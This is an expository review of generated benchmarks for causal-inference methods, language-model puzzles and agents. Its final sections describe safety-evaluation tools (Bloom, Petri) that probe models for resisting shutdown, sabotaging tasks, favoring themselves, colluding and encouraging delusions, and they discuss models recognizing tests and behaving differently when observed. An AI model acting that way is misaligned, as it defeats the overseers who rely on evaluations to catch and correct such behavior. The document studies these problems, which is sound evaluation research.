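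The errors in the neural spaces may be low because the problems were easy. The team suggests that small random networks tend to produce smooth relationships, which are easier to learn. These networks may also produce treatment effects close to zero. A baseline that always predicts zero would show how much of the accuracy comes from these small effects.

These four spaces used continuous variables, so the coverage guarantee does not apply to them. A second experiment used discrete variables and tested counterfactual estimates for individuals. DCM had a lower average error than CausalNF in all three spaces, by 0.20 to 0.52 in the first, but took at least 15 times as long. DCM's worst errors were also larger than CausalNF's in two of the spaces.

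Panayiotou's team also compared their generator's variety with that of 11 hand-made models from the CausalNF paper. On a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the models' properties, the generated models spread much more widely than the hand-made ones, which occupied a small area. The map supports the claim of greater variety, but t-SNE keeps similar items close together while distorting larger distances, so the map can't show what share of the space the generator covers.

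### Testing methods on several kinds of generator

CausalProfiler varies the settings within one program, while *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) compares methods across three kinds of causal model. The benchmark has 1,000 synthetic models that systematically vary the graph, equations and noise. Another 100 describe everyday processes with named variables. In one, wildfire smoke leads to a public alert, which changes how long people stay outdoors and how much smoke they inhale. The last 100 use scientific formulas, such as the conversion of a barometer reading to sea-level pressure.

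Li's team built this variety partly because of a new kind of method, the pretrained network. Seven of the 18 methods they tested are of this kind, and most of those seven learned causal discovery from large collections of generated models. Such a network can do well on a benchmark because the test models resemble its training data. Developers can also train directly on a public benchmark, so the team released only half of the models and kept the rest for a hidden test.

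The table gives average F1 scores for three of the pretrained networks, using data without interventions.

| Method | Synthetic | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that rankings change from one kind of model to another, and many do. CauScale, for example, scored 0.41 on the synthetic models but only 0.25 on everyday processes, the same as a method that orders the variables at random. But FoundCause had the highest F1 on all three kinds of generated data, and lost the lead only on real data. Although the three kinds were built quite differently, their agreement did not predict which method would lead on real data.

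Overlap with training data seems to explain only a small part of the pretrained networks' lead, which shrank only modestly on test categories that did not resemble each network's documented training data. All three kinds of generated data may still share some pattern that FoundCause uses. One way to look for it would be to measure R²-sortability in each kind and in the real data.

The real-data scores are also uncertain, because they come from 13 datasets with widely varying results and nobody has independently verified the published graphs used as correct answers. Errors in those graphs would probably lower most methods' scores, but they don't obviously explain why FoundCause's score fell so much more than CDFM's.

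The synthetic models also show how performance varies with the number of variables and samples. Most methods did worse as the number of variables grew from 10 to 100, but CauScale, which is designed for large graphs, improved from 0.35 to 0.48. More data helped most methods up to about 1,000 samples and had little effect after 2,000.

Ferdous and Gani found an even larger dependence on the generator. DYNOTEARS scored 0.99 on their linear data, but they also tested it on equations from TimeGraph, their earlier benchmark. On data with seasonal cycles but no long-term trend, its F1 was 0.21, compared with 0.10 for a random order, even though they had used the true graphs to choose the method's settings.

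Much of the drop comes from the shape of TimeGraph's equations, which use sines, cosines, squares and cubes. If A is symmetric around zero and B is A² plus noise, A determines most of B but has no correlation with it, so a linear method cannot detect the link. Variance was not a useful clue in these data either, with a varsortability of 0.56. In another version, trends raised varsortability to 1.00, but the sorting baseline still scored only 0.14, because the correct order doesn't help if the regression cannot detect the links. The test used only two random runs for each of nine graphs, and the two benchmarks use different graphs, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

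### The case for real interventions

Two years before the varsortability paper, Gentzel, Garant and Jensen argued in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (2019) that the field relied too much on generated data. They surveyed 111 papers on causal modeling, 91 of which evaluated a method. Of these, 74 used synthetic data, including 30 that used nothing else. Only six compared a method's predictions with the effects of interventions in a real system.

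Some critics of synthetic data have worried that researchers generate data that match their own assumptions. For example, someone whose algorithm outputs a graph without loops will usually generate data from such a graph. Researchers also have many settings to choose from when they test their own algorithms, and they can't include influences they don't know about. The sortability findings fit this critique, but they also show that a generator can mislead researchers who didn't intend to favor a method.

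Gentzel and colleagues also objected that most studies using synthetic data scored results by counting correct and incorrect arrows. This treats missing an arrow with a strength of 0.01 as equal to missing one with a strength of 2, though only the second matters much to someone planning an intervention. Garant (2016), in *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions*, had found that such scores often correspond poorly to how accurately a model predicts the effects of interventions. This is a reason to change the score, which researchers can do while still using generated data.

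Poinsot and colleagues defend synthetic experiments but accept most of these criticisms. Their main argument is that some questions can't be answered with real data. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each patient recovers. In one model, patients recover on heads whether or not they are treated. In another, untreated patients recover on heads and treated patients on tails. Half of each group recovers in both models, so even a randomized trial can't distinguish them. But an untreated patient who recovered would also have recovered with treatment only in the first model.

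Poinsot's team trained CausalNF on two models that produce the same data but imply different outcomes for individuals. CausalNF consistently learned the same one, so it made large errors whenever the other was true. Theory already implied that no method could use such data to tell the models apart. The experiment also showed that CausalNF's errors were systematic, which only a generator with known answers could reveal.

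Gentzel's team partly addressed this problem by running large software systems repeatedly with different settings, which comes close to observing the same case both with and without a treatment. The systems existed for other purposes, so nobody had designed them to suit a causal method. But results from software may not apply to medicine, and repeated runs still vary somewhat by chance.

The two sides mostly agree on using both real and synthetic data, but disagree more about which should come first. Gentzel and colleagues want to add real interventions to current tests, and they regard most studies without them as exploratory. Poinsot and colleagues agree that synthetic data are not enough, but want researchers to begin with simple generated cases, add one complication at a time and state exactly which models, questions and data they sampled and how. CausalArena's results on real data support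 Gentzel's priority for anyone choosing a method to use. Controlled changes to a generator have been more informative about why a method succeeds. For example, Reisach's team rescaled the data while keeping known graphs fixed, which allowed them to attribute NOTEARS's success to variance.

Fitting a generator to real data can introduce bias from the fitting method. Gentzel's team used two causal discovery algorithms, PC and GES, to learn models from their software data, then generated new data from each model and tested three algorithms on the new data. The errors differed considerably depending on whether PC or GES had built the generator.

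Poinsot's team found a similar weakness in RealCause, a popular program that trains a neural network to imitate a real dataset with a chosen treatment effect. For one version of IHDP, where the true average effect is 4.02, the original RealCause paper had reported an error of 0.17. Over 20 random seeds, the average error on that version was 0.38 and the largest was 1.77. With one seed and 100 versions of the dataset, the average error was 0.95 and the largest was 9.45. The best estimator under one seed could be among the worst under another. Poinsot and colleagues therefore recommend testing such programs on fully synthetic data, where the correct effect is known, before using them to judge other methods.

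## Language models and agents: tasks with adjustable difficulty

Evaluators test language models that are already trained, so generators for these models usually produce single questions, puzzles or games instead of whole datasets. The simplest kind is a template with blanks. A program could fill in "Maya buys *a* boxes of *b* pencils and gives away *c* pencils. How many are left?" and compute the answer, *ab* − *c*. If *a* ranges from 2 to 9, *b* from 5 to 24 and *c* from 1 to 9, and there are 50 possible names, this one template yields 72,000 questions. To score a response, the program extracts the final number and compares it with the computed answer.

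Other tasks need more than a formula to generate or check. The sudoku generator in *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) searches for solutions to each candidate grid and keeps the grid only if it has exactly one. Some puzzles have many correct solutions, so the evaluator simulates the model's moves one by one and rejects the response at the first illegal move.

The checking program can be wrong. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for a puzzle in which a checker may jump only over a checker of the other color. As described, the simulator tests only that the jump passes over a checker of either color, so it would accept some illegal solutions.

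Evaluators use these programs to get questions that no model can have memorized, to plot accuracy against difficulty, and to see whether irrelevant details change the result.

### Memorized questions and GSM-Symbolic

Developers train language models on text from the web, which can include published test questions and their answers. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) points to a possible sign of this in the AIME math contest, where people scored higher in 2025 than in 2024 but language models scored lower. The models may have seen the 2024 problems in training, but the 2025 contest could also have been easier for people and harder for models.

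Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues tested for memorization more directly in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular fixed benchmark of grade-school math problems, into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times, which gave them 50 test sets of 100 questions. Average accuracy was lower on the new versions than on the original questions, by between 0.3 points for GPT-4o (95.2 to 94.9 percent) and 9.2 points for the model that dropped most. Memorization would cause such a drop, but so would new numbers that are harder to calculate with.

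The team also emphasized how much a model's score varied between the 50 sets. For some models, the best and worst sets were 12 to 15 points apart. Chance could explain gaps of this size. If a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores differ by about 18 points on average. The gap expected from chance should be somewhat smaller here, because every set used the same 100 templates and some templates are easier than others.

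The largest drops came from adding a sentence that should not affect the answer. Accuracy fell by 17.5 to 65.7 points, depending on the model. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the added detail is that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Math exercises rarely include unnecessary numbers, so a model that has learned from them may treat every number as relevant, even if it can do the arithmetic.

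All of these models are now obsolete, and newer tests vary irrelevant details in more ways. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built 474 games in which a model asks questions to discover something hidden, such as the structure of a graph. They then reworded the games without changing the underlying problem, for example by turning the graph's nodes into patients who may have infected each other. They also inserted meaningless text or left the transcript of a different game in the conversation. These changes lowered accuracy moderately but consistently. Accuracy fell much further when the game gave a false answer to the model's second question and corrected it one turn later, but this changes the evidence as well as the wording.

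### New levels for game-playing agents

Agents that learn games by trial and error can also memorize. An agent that always trains on the same levels can learn a sequence of moves that works only there. To measure this, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) built Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels come from a generator. An agent trains on a chosen number of levels and then plays levels it has never seen. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much better on those than on new ones, and in some games the gap closed only after they had trained on about 10,000 levels.

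Procgen let researchers plot performance against the number of training levels, which they could not do with a game that has one fixed set of levels. But its test levels come from the same generator as its training levels, so success on them does not show that an agent could cope with a different game.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee's team at Apple used puzzles of increasing size to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In the best-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles it. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless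 their own agent is there too. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, ordinary versions of the models matched or beat the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better at medium sizes, and at large sizes both scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models also started writing shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

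Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus. One objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three people, so the evaluation had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles.

Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short because of real or perceived limits on length. At about ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, within the limit of 64,000, but 13 disks take about 82,000. The limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the moves take only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. When he asked several models for a short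 program that solves 15 disks, nearly all the answers were correct, though he ran only a few trials.

In a revision, Shojaee's team removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They defended their main conclusion with details that only a move-by-move simulator could provide. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, too early for the length of the solution to matter. Models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The team rejected the use of programs because they wanted to test whether models can carry out logical steps themselves, much as a teacher may ask students to integrate by hand.

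Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts per setting. They asked for only a few moves at a time so that the model didn't have to write a long answer. It still failed Tower of Hanoi consistently from about eight disks. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, which took almost 200 moves. The hardest River Crossing case for the model was five pairs with a boat that held three.

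The 100-pair puzzle is long but simple. One pair can take the others across one pair at a time, returning together to fetch the next, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. Repeating this takes 2 × 100 − 3 = 197 crossings. The five-pair puzzle is much shorter but needs careful planning, because its boat holds only three people and can't carry two pairs at once. Ranking the two puzzles by number of pairs would therefore get their order of difficulty wrong.

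### Can small errors explain a collapse?

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different explanation for the falling accuracy. They suggest that a language model makes small errors in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one. Over a long task these errors add up, and the output becomes wrong once their total crosses a threshold. If the total error can point in two independent directions, their formula simplifies to

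accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt.

The table applies this formula to the Tower of Hanoi and compares the result with that of a solver whose small chance of error is the same on every move. Both columns start from an invented accuracy of 99 percent at six disks.

| Disks | Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
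|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 99% | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 98% | 68% |
| 8 | 255 | 96% | 25% |
| 9 | 511 | 92% | 7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 85% | 2% |

In the last column, accuracy drops from nearly perfect to nearly zero over four disks, although the noise rate and method stay the same. A steep drop is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped reasoning or switched to guessing.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including arithmetic and list reversal, with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the model an algorithm and asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would be wrong. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the formula matched the curve. This result agrees with the Apple team's finding that supplying the algorithm doesn't prevent failure, but suggests the cause is unreliable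 execution.

A version of the formula in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well, so the match does not prove that attention errors are responsible. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and worked only after the prompt prescribed one method. Perhaps the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

Shuffling the labels addressed a weakness in the original experiment. Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly to avoid memorized test questions, but the standard Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position for each number of disks, so the 25 attempts at eight disks were all at the same puzzle. Its solution is also all over the web. They suggest that models may do worse at River Crossing because large examples of it are rare online.

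Newer models also lose accuracy as puzzles grow. In April 2026, Utsho's team tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report high accuracy on simple versions and drops that often exceeded 50 percent past a threshold. But they define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and even a gently falling curve has such a point. Developers have since released stronger models, so the sizes at which accuracy dropped don't establish limits on what language models can do.

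The remaining dispute is mostly about which ability matters. The curves matter to someone who needs a model to carry out hundreds of exact steps in text. But Raju and Netrapalli note that language models can easily write code for such problems, so the curves measure the wrong ability for a user who allows code.

### NOLLI: setting difficulty by accuracy

Choi's team set the difficulty of NOLLI's puzzles by a model's accuracy rather than by size. NOLLI has 15 types of puzzle, ten in both English and Korean and five only in Korean, making 25 tasks. Each task has 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard puzzles. The team adjusted each generator's parameters until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 75 percent of the easy puzzles, 50 percent of the medium ones and 25 percent of the hard ones, give or take 10 percentage points.

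For seven of the 15 types, the hard puzzles are no larger than the easy ones by the most obvious measure of size. Every sudoku is nine by nine, but the generator fills in 41 squares at the easy level and only 33 at the hard level. In the English cipher task, the hidden message has 20–24 characters at the easy level and only 6–10 at the hard level, but the hard level adds a second layer of encryption. The reference model's accuracy drops by 52 points.

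Another task asks for the Korean word for a relative, given a conversation about who is related to whom. Accuracy falls from 77 percent on the easy puzzles to 31 percent on the hard ones, even though the hard puzzles have chains of only two or three relationships instead of four or five. The hard puzzles also contain 112 irrelevant remarks instead of 15, and more of them involve close relatives whose names differ subtly. The team changed several parameters together to reach a target accuracy, which makes it difficult to tell what makes a puzzle hard, although the levels are still good for comparing models.

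Difficulty set this way depends on the reference model, but the order of the levels mostly held for other models. Accuracy fell from easy to hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task, excluding three models that scored below 3 percent overall. The team also adjusted the generators for four tasks using two other reference models. The expected order held in seven of eight checks on a model that had not been used to set the levels.

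As with BenchFill's questions, some settings may have reached the target partly by luck. Choi's team checked this by generating new puzzles for 24 levels. Twenty levels stayed within their bands, and the other four missed by at most 7 points.

NOLLI also varies the language of its puzzles, which should not affect the results. For eight types of puzzle, the same generator produces the English and Korean versions at the same settings. Across the 12 models above the 3 percent floor, English accuracy ranged from 2.7 points below Korean accuracy to 5.0 points above it. GPT-5.5 had the highest average across all 25 tasks, at 84.9 percent, ahead of Opus 4.8 (78.3) and Gemini 3.1 (73.6). But the order was reversed on the words for relatives, where Gemini 3.1 scored 69.0 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 45.7.

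### Agentick: four levels of difficulty for agents

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) tests agents that act over many steps. It has 37 tasks set on grids, such as finding keys to open doors, pushing boxes onto targets and herding sheep. Each task has four difficulty levels, which change settings such as the size of the grid, the number of objects and the length of the game. Every agent plays the same 25 generated games of each task at each level.

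The table compares GPT-5 mini, which was not trained on the tasks, with agents trained using PPO, a common method of learning by trial and error.

| Level | GPT-5 mini | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.494 | 0.606 |
| Medium | 0.332 | 0.277 |
| Hard | 0.223 | 0.160 |
| Expert | 0.189 | 0.104 |

PPO leads at the easy level but trails at the other three. A benchmark with only easy games would not have shown this reversal.

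These figures are probably normalized scores, although Berseth labels them success rates. On the normalized scale, a random player scores 0 and a strong hand-written program scores 1. The figures average 0.309 and 0.287 over the four levels, which matches the two agents' overall normalized scores, whereas PPO's average success rate was 0.196.

Chance matters a great deal for a single task. If an agent wins half its games, the standard error of its success rate over 25 games is

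√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10.

On one task at one level, two equally good agents would differ by at least 0.2 about one time in five, so a ranking there is weak evidence of which agent is better. Each figure in the table combines 37 × 25 = 925 games, which reduces the standard error to √(0.25/925), or about 0.016. Agentick weights its six task categories equally, and some have only three or four tasks, which raises the standard error to about 0.018. Normalized scores may vary more than simple wins and losses. Even so, luck in these games is unlikely to explain PPO's lead of 0.112 at the easy level or its deficit of 0.085 at the expert level.

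That calculation covers only new games of the same 37 tasks. Suppose the difference between the two agents varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.3. For a new set of 37 tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be at least 0.3/√37, or about 0.05, even if each agent played a million games. The generator can produce any number of games, but somebody has to design each new task.

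The reason for the reversal is also unclear. PPO trained a separate agent for each task at each level, with 2 million steps per agent. Its decline shows how much less a fixed amount of training achieves on harder games, not how well an agent trained on easy games plays hard ones. When games are longer, agents also play fewer of them within the 2 million steps. The PPO agents saw small gray images, while GPT-5 mini read the grid as text. Training PPO for longer at the harder levels would help show how much of its deficit comes from the training limit.

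### Training on the test's own generator

A generator can prevent a model from memorizing particular questions, but developers can still train on thousands of questions of the same kind. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is designed to make this easy. It offers more than 100 generators for tasks in areas such as algebra, logic and graph theory, each with adjustable difficulty and a program that checks answers. Researchers widely use it to test models and to train them by rewarding correct answers. According to Choi and colleagues, a later multilingual version covers 94 tasks in 14 languages.

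In Agentick, such training raised a small language model's overall score from 0.023 to 0.447, above GPT-5 mini's 0.309. Berseth trained the model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 250,000 examples of moves by the hand-written programs. The training games were different from the test games, but they came from the same 37 tasks.

Part of that gain came from overcoming a poor prompt. The score of 0.023 is for a model that had to name its move immediately. When the prompt asked for brief reasoning first, the untrained model scored 0.228 and the trained one 0.444. The second comparison better shows what the model learned about the tasks, and the gain is still large.

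Whether this is a problem depends on what the score is meant to measure. A company that wants an agent for these exact tasks should train on them, and can then test it fairly on new games. But the score of 0.447 is not evidence of a general ability to plan or navigate. To measure general ability, the evaluator would have to keep entire tasks out of training. Even that may not be enough if developers have trained on similar puzzles from another generator, and they don't always publish their training data.

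### Failures caused by the format

A model can also fail because it misreads the puzzle. Language models read tokens, not individual characters, and one token can contain several squares of a map drawn in text. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) argue in *SUBTOKENTEST* that mistakes in locating objects on such maps can look like mistakes in planning. They therefore test character-level skills on tasks that need very little reasoning. In one, the model reads a list of keystrokes and writes out the text they produce. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 got none of these right, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 94 percent and GPT-5 100 percent. The successful models often spelled out the characters one at a time, which took many more tokens.

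A model can score higher with a less natural input format. In Agentick, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 when given the grid as rows of symbols and 0.181 when given a description in ordinary sentences, with the same reasoning prompt. The games were identical, so the lower score came from the description, not from a harder task.

In NOLLI, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.3 percent of the English ciphers but only 5.7 percent of the Korean ones. Korean writing combines letters into syllable blocks, so the model has to split each block, shift the letters and reassemble the blocks. Choi's team tested these steps separately on 150 related puzzles. When the letters were already split, the 12 models shifted them correctly 97.9 percent of the time on average. When the models had to split the blocks first, accuracy fell to 26.7 percent. Nearly all the difficulty lay in converting between blocks and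 letters, which the cipher score alone would not have shown.

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with responses that a program can't read. Fan's team reported them as format errors, separate from wrong answers, while Shojaee's team analyzed only responses in the requested format. Dropping unreadable responses avoids penalizing a model for formatting errors, but it can make accuracy look too high if models break the format most often on puzzles they can't solve. Reporting the number of unreadable responses at each difficulty level would show whether this happens.

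### Tasks that no program can score

All these tests need an answer that a program can check, which rules out much of what people use language models for, such as summarizing a report, advising a patient or writing a tactful letter. A program can count the words in a summary but can't check whether it is fair. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning and may not represent problems that depend on knowledge of the world.

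Adding difficulty levels to a puzzle does not widen the range of tasks an evaluation covers. Results for the Tower of Hanoi from 3 to 12 disks cover that puzzle thoroughly, but someone choosing a model to answer customers' letters would learn very little from them. Evaluators can widen the range by having a language model rewrite existing questions, although they then lose the guarantee that the answers are still correct.

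## Generated scenarios for testing how models behave

To test how a model behaves, such as whether a chatbot is honest with a worried customer, evaluators have one language model write situations and another grade what the tested model does in them. No program can compute the right answer, so the evaluators also have to check the grader.

In an early example, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to generate 154 test sets of short questions. Many of the questions asked whether the model agreed with a statement, such as one about not wanting to be shut down. Crowdworkers agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels that marked which answer showed the behavior being tested. Answers to such questions record only what a model says it would do, while newer tools place the model in a simulated situation and record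 its actions.

### From a description to a score

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released two such tools in late 2025. Petri explores a model's conduct broadly, and Bloom measures how often one chosen behavior occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, give the example of "delusional sycophancy", in which a model encourages a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. The researcher supplies a description of the behavior and, optionally, some example transcripts. Bloom then goes through four stages:

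1. **Understanding.** A language model reads the description and examples and writes an account of how the behavior arises and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account.
2. **Ideation.** A model writes detailed scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and standing instructions for the tested model. One user might believe they can communicate with their pet by telepathy.
3. **Rollout.** A model called the auditor plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. The conversation ends when the behavior appears or the turns run out.
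4. **Judgment.** A judging model reads the transcript and scores the behavior from 1 to 10. Another model then writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. The auditor tries to bring out the behavior, so a rate of 20 percent does not mean that one in five ordinary conversations would show it.

Gupta's team tested 16 models on four behaviors. They generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behavior, or 19,200 conversations in total. They say the tests took only a few days to develop.

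| Behavior | Maximum turns | Simulated setting |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging delusions | 5 | A conversation with a user |
| Sabotaging a task when told to | 15 | A working environment with no user |
| Resisting shutdown | 5 | A working environment with no user |
| Favoring itself when judging | 1 | A choice between several options |

The settings differ between behaviors, so a higher rate for one behavior than another doesn't show that the model is more inclined to it.

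### Checking the judge

Gupta's team tested the judging models against 40 transcripts it had scored by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with the human scores of the 11 judges, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.86 correlation runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably improved their results.

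A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate elicitation rate. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would still rank them perfectly, but every true 5 and 6 would then meet the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also grouped the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1's scores agreed with human scores most consistently in the low and high groups, and the few large disagreements had no obvious pattern.

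Having a model judge the same transcript repeatedly shows whether it is consistent, but not whether its scores are correct, because it can make the same mistake every time. Over five repeats, Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied much more.

The true frequency of a behavior is unknown, so the team also tested Bloom on behaviors they had planted. They instructed models to act out ten quirks, such as flattery, and hid those instructions from the auditor and the judge. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for every quirk except self-promotion, which the ordinary model displayed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect strong versions of a behavior, but weaker evidence that a measured rate of 10 percent isn't really 5 or 15.

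### The range of a written prompt

Some of Bloom's settings are ordinary parameters, such as the number of turns, the number of examples and the amount of reasoning the auditor does. An evaluator can vary these and list the values tried. Gaps in a numeric parameter are also easy to find. GraphWorld's average degree runs from 1 to 20, and an evaluator can see that no graph fell between 12 and 15. An evaluator can't check coverage of a behavior description this way, because nobody can list every scenario a model might write from the phrase "delusional sycophancy" to count the missing ones, and there is no halfway point between two descriptions.

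Bloom has a diversity setting. For a set of 50 conversations, a diversity of 0.2 means the model writes ten distinct scenarios and four variations of each. When Gupta's team changed this setting, a language model's ratings of the sets' diversity changed with it. This confirms that the setting works, but a diverse set can still have gaps in coverage. For example, all 50 scenarios could be distinct without any of them involving a child.

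Low diversity also makes the results less certain. At an elicitation rate of 50 percent, 50 unrelated conversations give a standard error of 7 percentage points. If the 50 conversations were instead ten scenarios in five versions each, and all five versions of a scenario always came out the same way, there would in effect be only ten conversations, and the standard error would be 16 points.

Gupta and colleagues came closer to measuring coverage when they classified generated political questions by topic and slant. The result depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant. An evaluator could go further by counting combinations of user, topic and setting, as Truong and colleagues did for the social workers' prompts.

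The auditor also affects what a test finds. One planted quirk made the model more and more energetic as a conversation went on. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the instructed and ordinary models differed by about 1 point on the ten-point scale, compared with about 6 points with the other auditors. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the quirk was barely present.

Changing the auditor's settings can also change how the tested models rank. Gupta's team ranked four Claude models by how much they favored themselves and measured the agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation. It was only 0.38 across four levels of auditor reasoning, where random rankings would have an average agreement of 0.25. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly every setting,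 so that result is more reliable than the order of the other three.

### Petri and its library of scenarios

Petri starts from seed instructions, which briefly describe the situation the auditor should create. The auditor can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try another approach, which makes Petri better at finding unexpected behavior than at measuring how often it occurs. The first version had 111 seed instructions, and Anthropic tested 14 models on them.

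Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181, including situations in which several AI agents could collude. Two auditors ran every scenario on each tested model, producing 362 transcripts per model, and judges from three companies scored each transcript. Using several judges reduces the influence of any one judge's quirks, but the 1,086 scores per model still come from only 362 conversations.

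Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seed instructions give the model a chance to misbehave, and that number is "largely arbitrary". Suppose 20 of the 181 seed instructions give a model a chance to deceive and it does so in half of them, a rate of 5.5 percent across the full set. Adding 20 more of the same kind would raise the rate to 10 percent without any change in the model.

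The mix of seed instructions can also change which of two models looks more honest, just as the mix of recall and reasoning questions could change which model scored higher.

By 2026 Anthropic was running much larger audits of its own models. *Section 4a*, a set of online notes on the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios.

### When a model recognizes the test

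Adding scenarios doesn't make an evaluation more accurate if they all share the same signs of being artificial. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations but only 2 percent of those it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes 90 percent of the scenarios. The measured rate will be about 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 percent. Going from a hundred scenarios to a hundred thousand would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the real rate of 10 percent.

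Models now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

That figure shows how often the possibility came up, not whether the model concluded it was being tested or acted differently as a result. It also needs to be compared with the rate in real use. If the model had the same thought in 90 percent of ordinary jobs, the thought would hardly distinguish tests from real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both how readily four models draw this distinction and how well they can.

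Anthropic uses a stricter measure, in which an investigating model examines the tested model's internal states and a judge gives a score of 6 or more only if awareness of a test is connected to a concrete choice. By this measure, 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 qualified, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

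Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models at OpenAI handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what evaluators usually fear. The test situations may have been harder, but the researchers also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. In the experiment, telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the stated purpose was wrong.

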